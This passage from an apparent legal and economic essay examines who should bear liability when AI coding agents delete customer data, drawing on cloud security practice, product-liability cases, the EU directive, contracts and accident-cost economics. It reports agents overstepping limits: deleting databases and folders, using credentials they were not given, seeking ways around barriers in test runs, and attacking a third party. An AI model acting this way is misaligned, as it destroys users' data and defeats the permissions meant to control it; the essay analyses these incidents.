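### Flaws without numbers

Providers' own faults were also harder to find in public records. Security specialists track software flaws using CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, from a public catalogue that gives each flaw its own identifier. The numbers are mainly meant to help customers work out which updates they need. When a cloud provider finds a flaw in its own service, it can usually repair it for everyone at once, and customers have nothing to install, so for years such flaws usually got no number.

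If a customer suffered a break-in after failing to install an update, anyone could look up the flaw responsible, but when a provider fixed a flaw in its own service, there might be only a blog post or no public record at all. Counting CVE numbers would therefore have understated how often providers were at fault.

The security company Wiz helped start a public database of cloud flaws in 2022. In June 2024, Microsoft said it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to do anything. Google Cloud made the same commitment in November. Both commitments cover only critical flaws, and each company decides which of its own flaws are critical.

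AI models have no equivalent system for numbering defects. Incident databases number accidents, such as the loss of Bruno Lemos's database, but not the defects behind them. If GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to reuse the $HOME setting for temporary folders had an identifier, any company that had built a tool on Sol could look it up and add a safeguard, and OpenAI would have to say at some point which version of the model no longer had the defect. Developers can describe defects in system cards, but each developer chooses what to include and how to describe it, so a defect is hard to track from version to version.

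### Who answers for the model's conduct?

Several organisations have extended the shared responsibility model to AI. Microsoft's version has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built around it, and the way people use it. A company that buys a finished product such as Copilot leaves most of the platform and application to Microsoft, while one that runs its own model on rented servers takes on most of the work. The platform layer includes a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs. This filter would do little to protect the bookshop, because a command to delete a table is harmful only if it names the wrong table.

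AWS guides sort AI projects by who built the model, or by how much an agent can do without a person, and set out the security measures each kind needs. The customer has to put most of these measures in place. The guides give good advice on permissions, but they treat the model's behaviour mainly as a risk for the customer to contain.

Google's Secure AI Framework distinguishes companies that create models from companies that use them, and it includes "rogue actions" by agents among its risks. The main controls it recommends against rogue actions are narrow permissions and user approval, both of which are the job of the tool maker or the deployer. These controls would limit the damage most reliably, but neither makes the model less likely to attempt the deletion.

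The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, comes closest to giving the developer a share of responsibility. Its AI Controls Matrix, published in 2025, lists 243 controls and shows which parties are responsible for each, with the model provider listed separately from the cloud provider and the company that builds the application. But the controls mostly describe processes such as testing and documentation, so a developer could follow all of them and still release a model that deletes the wrong folder in one out of a hundred clean-ups.

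None of the four seems to make the developer responsible for how often its model takes a destructive step nobody requested. This is odd by AWS's reasoning, which makes the provider responsible for whatever the customer can't change. The bookshop's owner can change a password but can't retrain a model, just as an S3 user can change a permission but can't repair AWS's servers.

### Fixed rules and rates

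One reason for the omission may be that a model's behavior is hard to specify. S3 must follow certain rules every time. If a customer has blocked public access and S3 gives a stranger a file anyway, that single failure proves that S3 is at fault. No such rule describes what a model will do when it is blocked. Developers know its behavior only as a rate, such as the 19 percent of test runs in which GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around a barrier. Some bad runs are expected at that rate, so one bad run does not prove a fault in the way that one leaked file does.

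Some parts of an agent product do have fixed rules. If a tool maker promises that a planning mode will not run commands, a single command breaks the promise, as happened with the bug in Cursor's Plan Mode. The cloud model fits approvals, permissions and deletion delays quite well, because customers can check each as they would an S3 setting.

Cloud companies also make promises about rates. AWS refunds part of a customer's bill if S3 is available for less than 99.9 percent of a month. A developer could likewise promise that its model will make no more than one unauthorised deletion in 1,000 tasks. But whether a deletion was unauthorised is much harder to agree on than whether S3 was available, because it depends on what the user asked for and what the agent could have known. The rate would also depend on the tasks and the tool, as Qu and colleagues found when they ran the same model in four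 products. The developer would probably have to limit its promise to a fixed set of tests, and a model may behave better in tests than in actual use.

A single customer also sees too few tasks to check the promise. Suppose the true rate is two deletions in 1,000 tasks, twice what the developer promised, and a customer runs 1,000 tasks and suffers two deletions. If the model had kept to the promised rate, the chance of at least two deletions would still have been

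1 − 0.999^1000 − 1000 × 0.001 × 0.999^999 ≈ 0.26

or about one in four, so the customer has proved very little. If 100 such customers pooled their records, they would have about 200 deletions where the promise allowed for 100, and chance could hardly explain a difference that large. The developer, or anyone else who collected all the reports, could see that the model was worse than promised. The bookshop's owner might run a few hundred tasks in a year and never find out.

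## How does product liability divide fault between maker and user?

After a single accident, a court may have to decide whether a product was defective, even though a customer can hardly prove from a few hundred tasks that a model is worse than its developer promised. American courts have made such decisions about cars and factory machines for decades, often when the user had plainly made a mistake. They usually divide the losses by *comparative fault*, which means each party bears damages in proportion to its fault.

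### Three kinds of defect

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's 1998 summary, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which sorts defects into three kinds.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. This category fits AI models badly, because every copy of a model is the same, and a model that deletes the wrong table is usually working as its developer trained it. A fault in the servers that run the model would fit better. Anthropic found in September 2025 that such faults had degraded some of Claude's answers.

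A *design defect* affects every unit. Under the Restatement, the injured person must show that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts weigh what the alternative would cost, how useful the product would remain and whether the change would create new dangers. If a model-level defect fits any category of product defect, it is this one. For the bookshop, one alternative would be a model trained to stop when it can't clear a table, and another would be a coding tool that asks before it uses a password on a second database.

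A product has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk and the maker didn't give them. Anthropic had disclosed that Opus 4.6 sometimes used credentials it had not been given, which was a kind of warning. But PocketOS used the model through Cursor, and someone at PocketOS would have had to look for the disclosure.

Makers also have to plan for *foreseeable misuse*. People stand on chairs and look at their phones while driving, and a maker can't escape liability just by pointing out that they shouldn't. The more bizarre the misuse, the weaker the claim against the maker. Cloud companies had watched their customers grant too much access for years, so an owner who pastes in a password that opens a database the product doesn't need is misusing it in a foreseeable way. That carelessness may reduce what the owner can recover, but the maker should still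 have designed the product with it in mind.

### The punch press and the Corvair

*Bexiga v. Havir* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1972) is the closest old case to an argument about permissions. John Bexiga Jr., a young factory worker, was feeding metal by hand into a punch press that he operated with a foot pedal when the ram came down on his right hand. Havir, the manufacturer, had sold the press without any safety device, and buyers in the trade customarily fitted their own. The lower courts dismissed the claim.

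The Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial. An engineer had testified that Havir could have designed the press to run only when the operator pushed two buttons, placed to keep both hands clear of the ram. If such a device was feasible, the court held, the maker could not leave installing it to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". Not every buyer would fit a guard, and only the maker could ensure that every press had one. The court also refused to let Havir blame Bexiga for putting his hand under the ram, because a guard was supposed to prevent injury from exactly that mistake.

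The employer resembles the deployer because it chose the machine, knew the job and could have fitted a guard. But Bexiga had no part in the decision that led to him losing the use of his hand, whereas the bookshop's owner both chose the password and suffered the loss. An employee's injury is a stronger reason to override a business arrangement than an employer's lost data.

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court ruled that a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, even if a driver's error caused it. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering column back into his head. He didn't claim that the steering had caused the crash. General Motors argued that cars are not meant for collisions and that it had no duty to design for them. The court disagreed because collisions are a "frequent and inevitable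 contingency" of driving.

Under *Larsen*, the maker is responsible only for the harm the person would not have suffered in a better car. It would be sensible to apply the same rule to Railway's part in the PocketOS deletion, since the missing 48-hour delay caused most of Saturday's disruption but not Friday's.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case about Tesla's Autopilot is the best recent example of a jury dividing fault between a careless user and the maker of an automated product. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

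On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's limit of 45 miles per hour and took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

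McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking", and later accepted that watching the road was his job. But the car's sensors had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and the car neither sounded an alert nor braked. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In three months, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by shifting the car into Park and then into Drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict it.

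Before the trial, Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it (Fortune, 2025). This closely resembles Amazon's "user error, not AI". Blaming the driver had worked before. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In August 2025, the Benavides jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent.

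The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, put Angulo's part at $70 million, which leaves $59 million for Benavides Leon's estate. Each share of the fault then becomes a share of the money:

| Claimant | Total loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
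| Estate of Naibel Benavides Leon | $59.0 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

Florida makes each party pay only its own share of the damages. McGee was not a defendant in this trial, so the verdict doesn't require him to pay his $86.4 million share. The victims had sued him separately and settled, and unless that settlement was very large, they will bear most of his share themselves. Victims of a deployer with little money would face the same shortfall, because the deployer's percentage reduces what the maker owes whether or not the deployer can pay.

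The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, and did not divide them between Tesla and McGee. They make up more than four fifths of Tesla's total of about $243 million, so that total is a poor guide to what a defendant 33 percent at fault normally pays. Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages that remain after subtracting the driver's share. The cap would then be about $128 million (3 × $42.6 million), and McGee's fault would reduce Tesla's punitive damages as well as the compensation it owes the victims.

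Florida courts have two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and how its risks compare with those of a reasonable alternative. The victims in *Benavides v. Tesla* proposed software that kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Business groups supporting Tesla reply in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida judges a design by what was possible when the maker built the product. They add that more braking would have meant more false alarms, and that a car that stops for a nonexistent hazard may be hit from behind.

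Tesla's point about braking seems strong. It says that no car in the world would have stopped for an object off the road while the driver was pressing the accelerator, and one of the victims' own experts never firmly said that the emergency brake should have worked. The other two changes are harder to dismiss. Tesla objects that the experts named no comparable 2019 car with "all of those features", but since 2017 General Motors had been selling a system that ran only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera. It is less certain that those features would have saved Benavides Leon, because McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as people do at that intersection.

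In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

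Even if the best-known recent verdict against a maker that blamed the driver were reversed, juries could still divide fault between maker and user. A jury can find the user twice as much at fault as the maker and still find a defect, because it doesn't have to choose one explanation.

### The European directive

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can make an old product count as new.

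The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. American courts are still working out whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a family's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead on the basis that its app was a product, but that was an early ruling in one case.

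A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". A maker can't make a dangerous product safe by listing its dangers. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for harm that behaviour causes. So a developer could not defend itself simply by saying that nobody told the agent to delete anything.

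The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If Cursor sold a defective coding tool because the Claude model inside it was defective, an injured person could claim the full amount from either company. Anthropic would have a defence if it could prove that the problem came from Cursor's design or from Cursor's instructions to Anthropic. The two companies might dispute this, since Qu and colleagues found that the same Claude model overstepped far more often in some tools than in others. It did so most in Claude Code, which Anthropic also makes, so Anthropic could not blame another company's design there.

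The directive's rules on proof help victims of AI systems most. A court must presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or sells something that obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely. The same standard applies to showing that the defect caused the damage. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. In each case the maker can try to prove the opposite.

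The directive also differs from Florida law in how it treats other people's mistakes. If a defect and a third party's conduct together caused the damage, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. The maker may then try to recover some of the money from the third party under national law. If the victim was at fault, a court may reduce or remove the maker's liability.

If the Benavides crash had happened under these rules and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed both victims the full $129 million instead of $42.6 million, because McGee was a third party. Tesla would also have borne the risk that McGee couldn't pay. A European court would probably have valued the losses far lower, though, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. If McGee had been injured himself, his own fault could have reduced or eliminated his claim.

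For agents, the deployer is usually the victim, as the bookshop's owner was, so the rule about the victim's fault, which varies by state, would matter most. In California, an owner who was 67 percent at fault could still recover 33 percent of a loss that the law covers. Under a rule Florida adopted in 2023, someone more than half responsible for their own harm generally recovers nothing. A deployer there whose share of the fault passes 50 percent would generally bear the whole loss, as if only the deployer were to blame, even if a jury thinks the product was defective.

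### Why PocketOS falls to contract

None of this would have helped PocketOS much, because both legal systems are mainly concerned with injured people and damaged things.

The European directive compensates only natural persons, which excludes companies. It covers the destruction of data, including the cost of restoring them, but not if anyone used the data for professional purposes. This exclusion is broader than the one for other property, since a laptop used for both work and personal purposes is covered but a file used for both is not. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either. A rental company that lost a Saturday's business because PocketOS was offline would therefore have no claim under the directive, and neither would a customer whose only loss was the cost of renting another car.

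The rules could help some people in Europe if a product sold after 9 December deleted their personal folders, as GPT-5.6 Sol has done. But someone with a backup may have no financial loss to claim, and a court might reduce the award to a user who had knowingly switched on full access.

In the United States, the *economic loss rule* generally stops people from using product liability to recover purely financial losses. The Supreme Court applied it in 1986, in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval*, to turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that businesses can deal with such losses in their contracts, by negotiating a warranty or accepting a lower price without one. The rule still lets a customer recover for damage to property other than the product, which might matter for agents, because a database is clearly not part of the coding agent that deleted it. But American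 courts haven't settled whether stored data count as property for this purpose, so a business that relied on this argument would take a considerable risk.

There are decent reasons for both limits. The financial losses from one accident spread widely, as they did from PocketOS to the rental companies and their waiting customers, and no maker could predict or insure the total. The EU excluded professional data partly to avoid too many lawsuits. Still, product liability provides the least coverage for the loss of a company's data, which is the most common serious accident with a coding agent.

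### What the contracts allow

Developers write their standard contracts so that they owe very little for a deleted database. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms excluded liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. With some exceptions, they limited each side's remaining liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over the model's output but made no similar promise about deletions. Cursor's standard terms offered its service "as is" and likewise tied the company's liability to what the customer had recently paid.

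For a small customer, such a limit is close to no liability at all. If the bookshop pays $20 a month for its coding agent and loses orders worth $30,000, a 12-month limit gives it at most

12 × $20 = $240

or 0.8 percent of the loss. Even that assumes the owner can prove that the company broke the contract and that the loss isn't of an excluded kind. The amount also doesn't depend on how the agent behaved. The owner would get the same $240 whether the model had made a one-in-a-million mistake or one that its developer had seen hundreds of times, unless the conduct was bad enough to fall under an exception.

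PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it presumably had no contract with Anthropic for this work. Anthropic's liability limits may therefore not have bound PocketOS, but PocketOS also had no contractual promise from Anthropic to enforce. It would have needed a claim outside contract, which would have faced the economic loss rule. Cursor could in principle have claimed against Anthropic, but it had little reason to if its own terms already protected it from claims by PocketOS.

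Limits like these are normal in the software business and not always unfair. A company that charges $20 a month can't insure every database its customers might connect to it. The customer knows what the data are worth and can buy a backup for much less than the developer would have to charge for unlimited cover. Large customers can also negotiate better terms, though the bookshop can't. In Europe, a maker can't use such terms against people whom the directive protects.

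### Expert buyers and component suppliers

*Bexiga* has limits even for physical injuries. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court considered a case in which a school bus had backed into a driver in the bus company's yard. The maker had offered a reversing alarm as an option, but the company had declined it because the noise would bother the neighbours. The court held that a maker is not liable for leaving out an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product well and knows that the device is available, the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks.

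This precedent strongly supports holding the deployer responsible. A professional engineer who turns off both Codex's built-in sandbox and its automatic review resembles the bus company, as does a company that builds its own agent on a raw model and tests it for months. The comparison is weaker for the bookshop's owner, who may not know what a sandbox is. It also depends on the buyer understanding the danger. The bus company knew that buses reverse and that drivers can't see directly behind them, but few deployers know how often a particular model searches for passwords.

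A related rule protects companies that supply parts. Under the Restatement, a supplier is liable if its component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. It is not liable merely because someone else put a sound component to a dangerous use. For example, a steel company doesn't have to inspect every ladder made from its steel. A developer could argue that a general-purpose model is like steel, and that the tool maker decided to connect it to a command line.

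That argument is reasonable when a buyer puts a model to an unexpected use. It is weak for Claude or GPT in a coding agent, because their developers train them for this work, test them on it, advertise the results and sell coding agents of their own. A model's tendency to delete things when it is stuck is present in the component before a tool maker builds on it, though the tool may reduce or worsen that tendency.

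Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a similar problem in regulation. They conclude that because no company in the chain knows all the risks, putting the whole burden on any one party would make it answer for things it doesn't know about or control. Microsoft, which sells AI services in several of these roles, funded the research, but the conclusion doesn't obviously favour it. The researchers would keep the user primarily responsible and add duties for the other parties.

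### Proving a defect in a model

Even a victim whose loss the law covers would have trouble proving that a model was defective, since a single incident seldom shows this.

The law usually requires a maker to foresee the kind of harm, not the particular accident, so foreseeability is less of an obstacle to holding developers liable than it may seem. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained, and nobody could have predicted that an agent would delete PocketOS's database on 24 April. But developers publish test results on destructive actions, and a company that has measured how often its model takes such actions can't easily claim that it couldn't foresee this kind of harm.

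The alternative design is harder to show, because a claimant would need a version of the model that was feasible at the time, did less damage and was still useful. Under the European directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or appears later. American federal courts don't allow a claimant to use a later repair as proof that the original was defective, although the claimant can use it to show that the repair was feasible if the maker denies this. Companies can therefore improve their products without creating proof that the old ones were defective, so the instructions OpenAI added to Codex in July 2026 would not by themselves prove a defect in GPT-5.6 Sol.

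The claimant also has to show that the alternative would probably have prevented this accident, and a safer model only makes accidents rarer. If it fails only in situations where the older model would have failed too, then

chance that it would have prevented a given accident = 1 − (safer model's rate ÷ older model's rate)

In most civil cases, the claimant must show a probability above 50 percent. In Anthropic's simulated test, the failure rates were 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview, which gives 1 − (0.8 ÷ 8.2), or about 90 percent. In the replays of real sessions, the newer model's rate was roughly half the older one's, which gives about 50 percent, so the claimant might lose. The two companies' lawyers would therefore argue at length about which test resembled the accident. Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals, where some have asked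 whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

A change to the instructions or the tool would be easier to prove. The confirmation policy that stopped Sol's destructive actions in OpenAI's office test is an inexpensive alternative, and its effect has been measured. Claimants may therefore do better challenging the tool maker's design than the developer's training, even if the training was the deeper cause. Lawsuits would then tend to lead companies to fix the tool first, much as Replit and Railway did without being sued.

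### New laws and bills

Some lawmakers want to make it easier to bring claims against developers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially concerning model developers.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault. A developer can, for example, argue that the customer misconfigured the system and ask the jury to assign the customer a percentage of the fault.

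The AI LEAD Act would go much further. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would create federal product liability claims for AI systems, including for defective design and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable in narrower circumstances, mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, and it would restrict contract terms that waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. If courts applied those provisions to businesses, a company like PocketOS might have a claim that it lacks today. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

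The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording seems to cover the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the victim had no dealings with the agents that attacked it. It is less clear that the bill would help a deployer whose agent deleted the deployer's own database, because the deployer is a customer of the developer, or of one of the developer's customers, and so perhaps not a third party.

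## What does each rule give the developer a reason to fix?

A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi was one of the first to analyse liability this way, around 1970. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the total cost of accidents, including what people spend on avoiding them. It would do this by making the *cheapest cost avoider* pay, meaning the party that could avoid the accident at the lowest cost.

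This works best when either party can prevent the accident alone, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. An agent's deletion is usually different, because careful permissions still let some harmful actions through and a better model still attempts some. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, analysed accidents in which both sides can take care. For a developer and a deployer, the total to minimise is

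total cost = deployer's precautions + developer's precautions + chance of the accident × loss

Suppose an agent has a 4 percent chance each year of destroying data worth $1,000,000 to its deployer. Careful permissions cost the deployer $4,000 a year and cut the chance by three quarters. A better model costs the developer $4,000 per deployer and cuts it by four fifths.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
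|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 4% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Careful permissions only | $4,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Better model only | $4,000 | 0.8% | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Both | $8,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here, but a rule that relied on the developer alone would forgo the $2,000 that permissions still save. These numbers are invented, and different ones can weaken the case for doing both. If the better model only halved the chance, as Mythos Preview roughly did in Anthropic's replayed sessions, doing both would cost $13,000, just $1,000 less than permissions alone.

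### When only the deployer pays

If the deployer bears every loss, it will pay for careful permissions, which save it $26,000 overall. The developer would spend $4,000 on a better model and get nothing back unless customers paid more for it. If they don't, the total stays at $14,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the general lesson from Shavell's work that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that never has to pay for it will tend to invest too little in preventing it. A business whose contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees is already close to bearing every loss itself.

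Even the $14,000 figure holds only if deployers know the risk. If they think the chance is 0.4 percent instead of 4 percent, they expect to lose $4,000 a year and see no reason to spend $4,000 on permissions that would cut this loss to $1,000. Nobody takes any precautions, so the true total is $40,000. Deployers can easily make this mistake because, as Reed and colleagues point out, users may not know about failures that companies further up the supply chain have already identified.

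### Could customers pay for the better model?

Someone who wants only the deployer to pay can reasonably reply that the deployer would pay the developer for a better model. A deployer with careful permissions still expects to lose $10,000 a year. The better model would reduce this to $2,000, so the deployer should be willing to pay up to $8,000 more for it. The developer can supply it for $4,000. Any extra payment between $4,000 and $8,000 leaves both of them better off and brings the total down to $10,000, with no change in the law.

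In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) model mathematically a doctor who can be liable for following an algorithm that is less accurate for some groups of patients. Low liability makes the doctor use the algorithm less for those patients. As liability rises, the company that designs the algorithm improves its accuracy for them, and the doctor uses it more again. Liability for the user can therefore lead the developer to improve its product, but users may at first just avoid it.

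Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a stronger result using a model with one AI provider and several competing customers. If the law moves part of the existing liability from the customers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody's safety spending changes. This seriously challenges the view that developer liability will produce safer AI models. But the result assumes that each customer negotiates both its own safety spending and the fee with the provider, whereas the bookshop's owner accepts a standard price and standard terms.

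Tsoy also shows why a provider may invest too little. Suppose the developer in the example has 1,000 deployers, so that the better model costs a total of $4 million and is worth $8 million to them. No customer will fund a $4 million project that saves it $8,000. The developer could fund the project itself and raise its prices. But if bargaining leaves it with only 40 percent of the customers' gain, it earns $3.2 million from a $4 million project and loses $800,000. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, because the customers would be willing to pay for more safety together, but don't get it by negotiating separately. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about marketplaces for agents' add-ons. Testing how add-ons behave together benefits everyone, but whoever does it bears the cost, so each company's best choice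 may be to do none.

The problem shrinks as the developer gains customers. If the $4 million pays for a single training project, the cost is the same for 10,000 deployers, who would gain $80 million in total. The developer would break even by capturing 5 percent of that gain. The largest developers have far more than 10,000 customers, so they should have a strong reason to build safer models even if only deployers pay, as long as customers can recognise a safer model.

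A deployer will also pay only to avoid losses that it bears. If half of the $1,000,000 loss falls on the deployer's customers, as much of the PocketOS disruption did, the better model is worth only $4,000 to the deployer, and the developer has nothing to gain from supplying it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, find the same weakness in a model of agents that work inside users' online accounts. The agent's provider captures only part of the value of reducing risk, so it invests too little when some of the harm falls on the platform or on outsiders.

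Making deployers more careful can also weaken demand for a better model. In the example, the better model is worth $32,000 to a deployer with loose permissions but only $8,000 to one with careful permissions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a more harmful effect in a model of regulation. If a weak safety standard applies only to the companies that adapt a general-purpose model, its developer can spend less on safety and leave those companies to meet the standard. The final product can then be less safe than it would be without the rule. Tsoy doesn't find this effect in a model that includes competition between the customers, so it may depend on how the market works.

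### Can buyers tell which model is safer?

Shavell's 1980 paper uses the example of food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty kitchen loses business, so restaurants take proper care even if they never have to pay for an illness. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for better hygiene, so it has no reason to spend money on it. Similarly, deployers can give a developer that isn't liable a reason to fix defects if they know how risky its product is, but not if they know only the average risk of such products.

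Luan and colleagues assume that doctors know how accurate the algorithm is, either from published tests or from experience. A deployer would learn very little about rare disasters from experience. If the deployer in the example set careful permissions, it would lose its data about once in 100 years with the old model and once in 500 years with the better one.

Published scores help more. A buyer who read OpenAI's system card could have learned that Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, overwrote users' work more often than Sol. But these scores are hard to compare across companies, because each company designs its own test. Qu and colleagues did compare models from different companies, and found that the safest choice depended on the coding product. Some buyers don't choose a model, because a tool such as Kiro can choose one for each task.

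Jer Crane's choice of model for PocketOS shows how someone can buy a highly regarded model without getting the most careful one, though one founder's choice is little evidence about buyers in general.

Insurers could make the comparison for their customers. An insurer with thousands of policies would see losses that no single deployer sees often enough to learn from. In the example, it could charge a careful deployer about $10,000 a year for the old model and $2,000 for the better one, before its own costs. The deployer would then only have to compare prices. But developers replace their models every few months, so an insurer's records might mostly cover models that nobody uses any more. Insurers also have a reason to influence a company only if it can be made to pay, so if developers owe nothing, their insurers have no reason to ask about training. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*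 (2025), which examines whether insurers could act as regulators of AI developers, notes that the scope of liability limits what insurers can do.

Sales figures would be a good test of the market reply. If companies had moved away from GPT-5.6 Sol after the deletions in July 2026, or if many required a limit on the rate of destructive actions before buying a model, developers would have a strong reason to compete on safety. Neither Luan and colleagues nor Tsoy measured this, because both papers are theoretical.

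### When only the developer pays

If the developer has to cover every loss in full, the deployer gains nothing by spending $4,000 on permissions. The developer supplies the better model, the deployer leaves access unrestricted, and the total cost is $12,000. This is $2,000 less than when only the deployer pays, but the advantage depends on the invented numbers. If the better model only halved the chance of a loss, the total would be $24,000.

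Real deployers wouldn't become completely careless, since compensation can't restore a lost weekend or a customer's trust. But evidence from small aircraft suggests that some carelessness is likely. A 1994 US law exempted manufacturers from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok used this cut-off to study how owners behaved in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). The end of manufacturer liability was associated with a drop of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners seem to have achieved this largely by flying somewhat less and changing the kind of flying they did. They already had a strong reason to be careful, because a crash could kill them, so deployers who risk only money might respond even more.

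The manufacturers had built these aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them. This makes the study a clean test of how owners respond, but it can't show how liability affects design. A developer can retrain a model it released last month, so ending the developer's liability would also remove a reason to retrain it.

A developer that pays for everything also has to recover the money. In the example, it would spend $4,000 on the better model and expect to pay $8,000 in compensation, so it would have to charge each deployer $12,000 more. A company that valued the agent at $11,000 would stop using it, although the agent would be worth having if both sides took care. The developer might instead keep its agent away from live databases, which would prevent these deletions but also a lot of useful work.

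Something similar may have happened with small aircraft before the 1994 law. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new small aircraft by 90 percent. People flew older planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also boosted sales of homebuilt planes, which had more accidents. A severe recession in the early 1980s may also explain part of the fall in sales. But a deployer that can't afford a commercial agent could likewise turn to an old or freely downloadable model, with nobody behind it to pay for its mistakes.

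### Splitting the loss

In the example, dividing every loss by a fixed percentage can't give both the developer and the deployer enough reason to take precautions, because the shares they would need to bear add up to more than 100%. If the deployer is careful, the developer has to spend $4,000 to prevent $8,000 of expected losses, so it will do this only if it bears more than half of them. Once the model is better, the deployer has to spend $4,000 on permissions to prevent $6,000 of losses, so it must bear more than two thirds of them.

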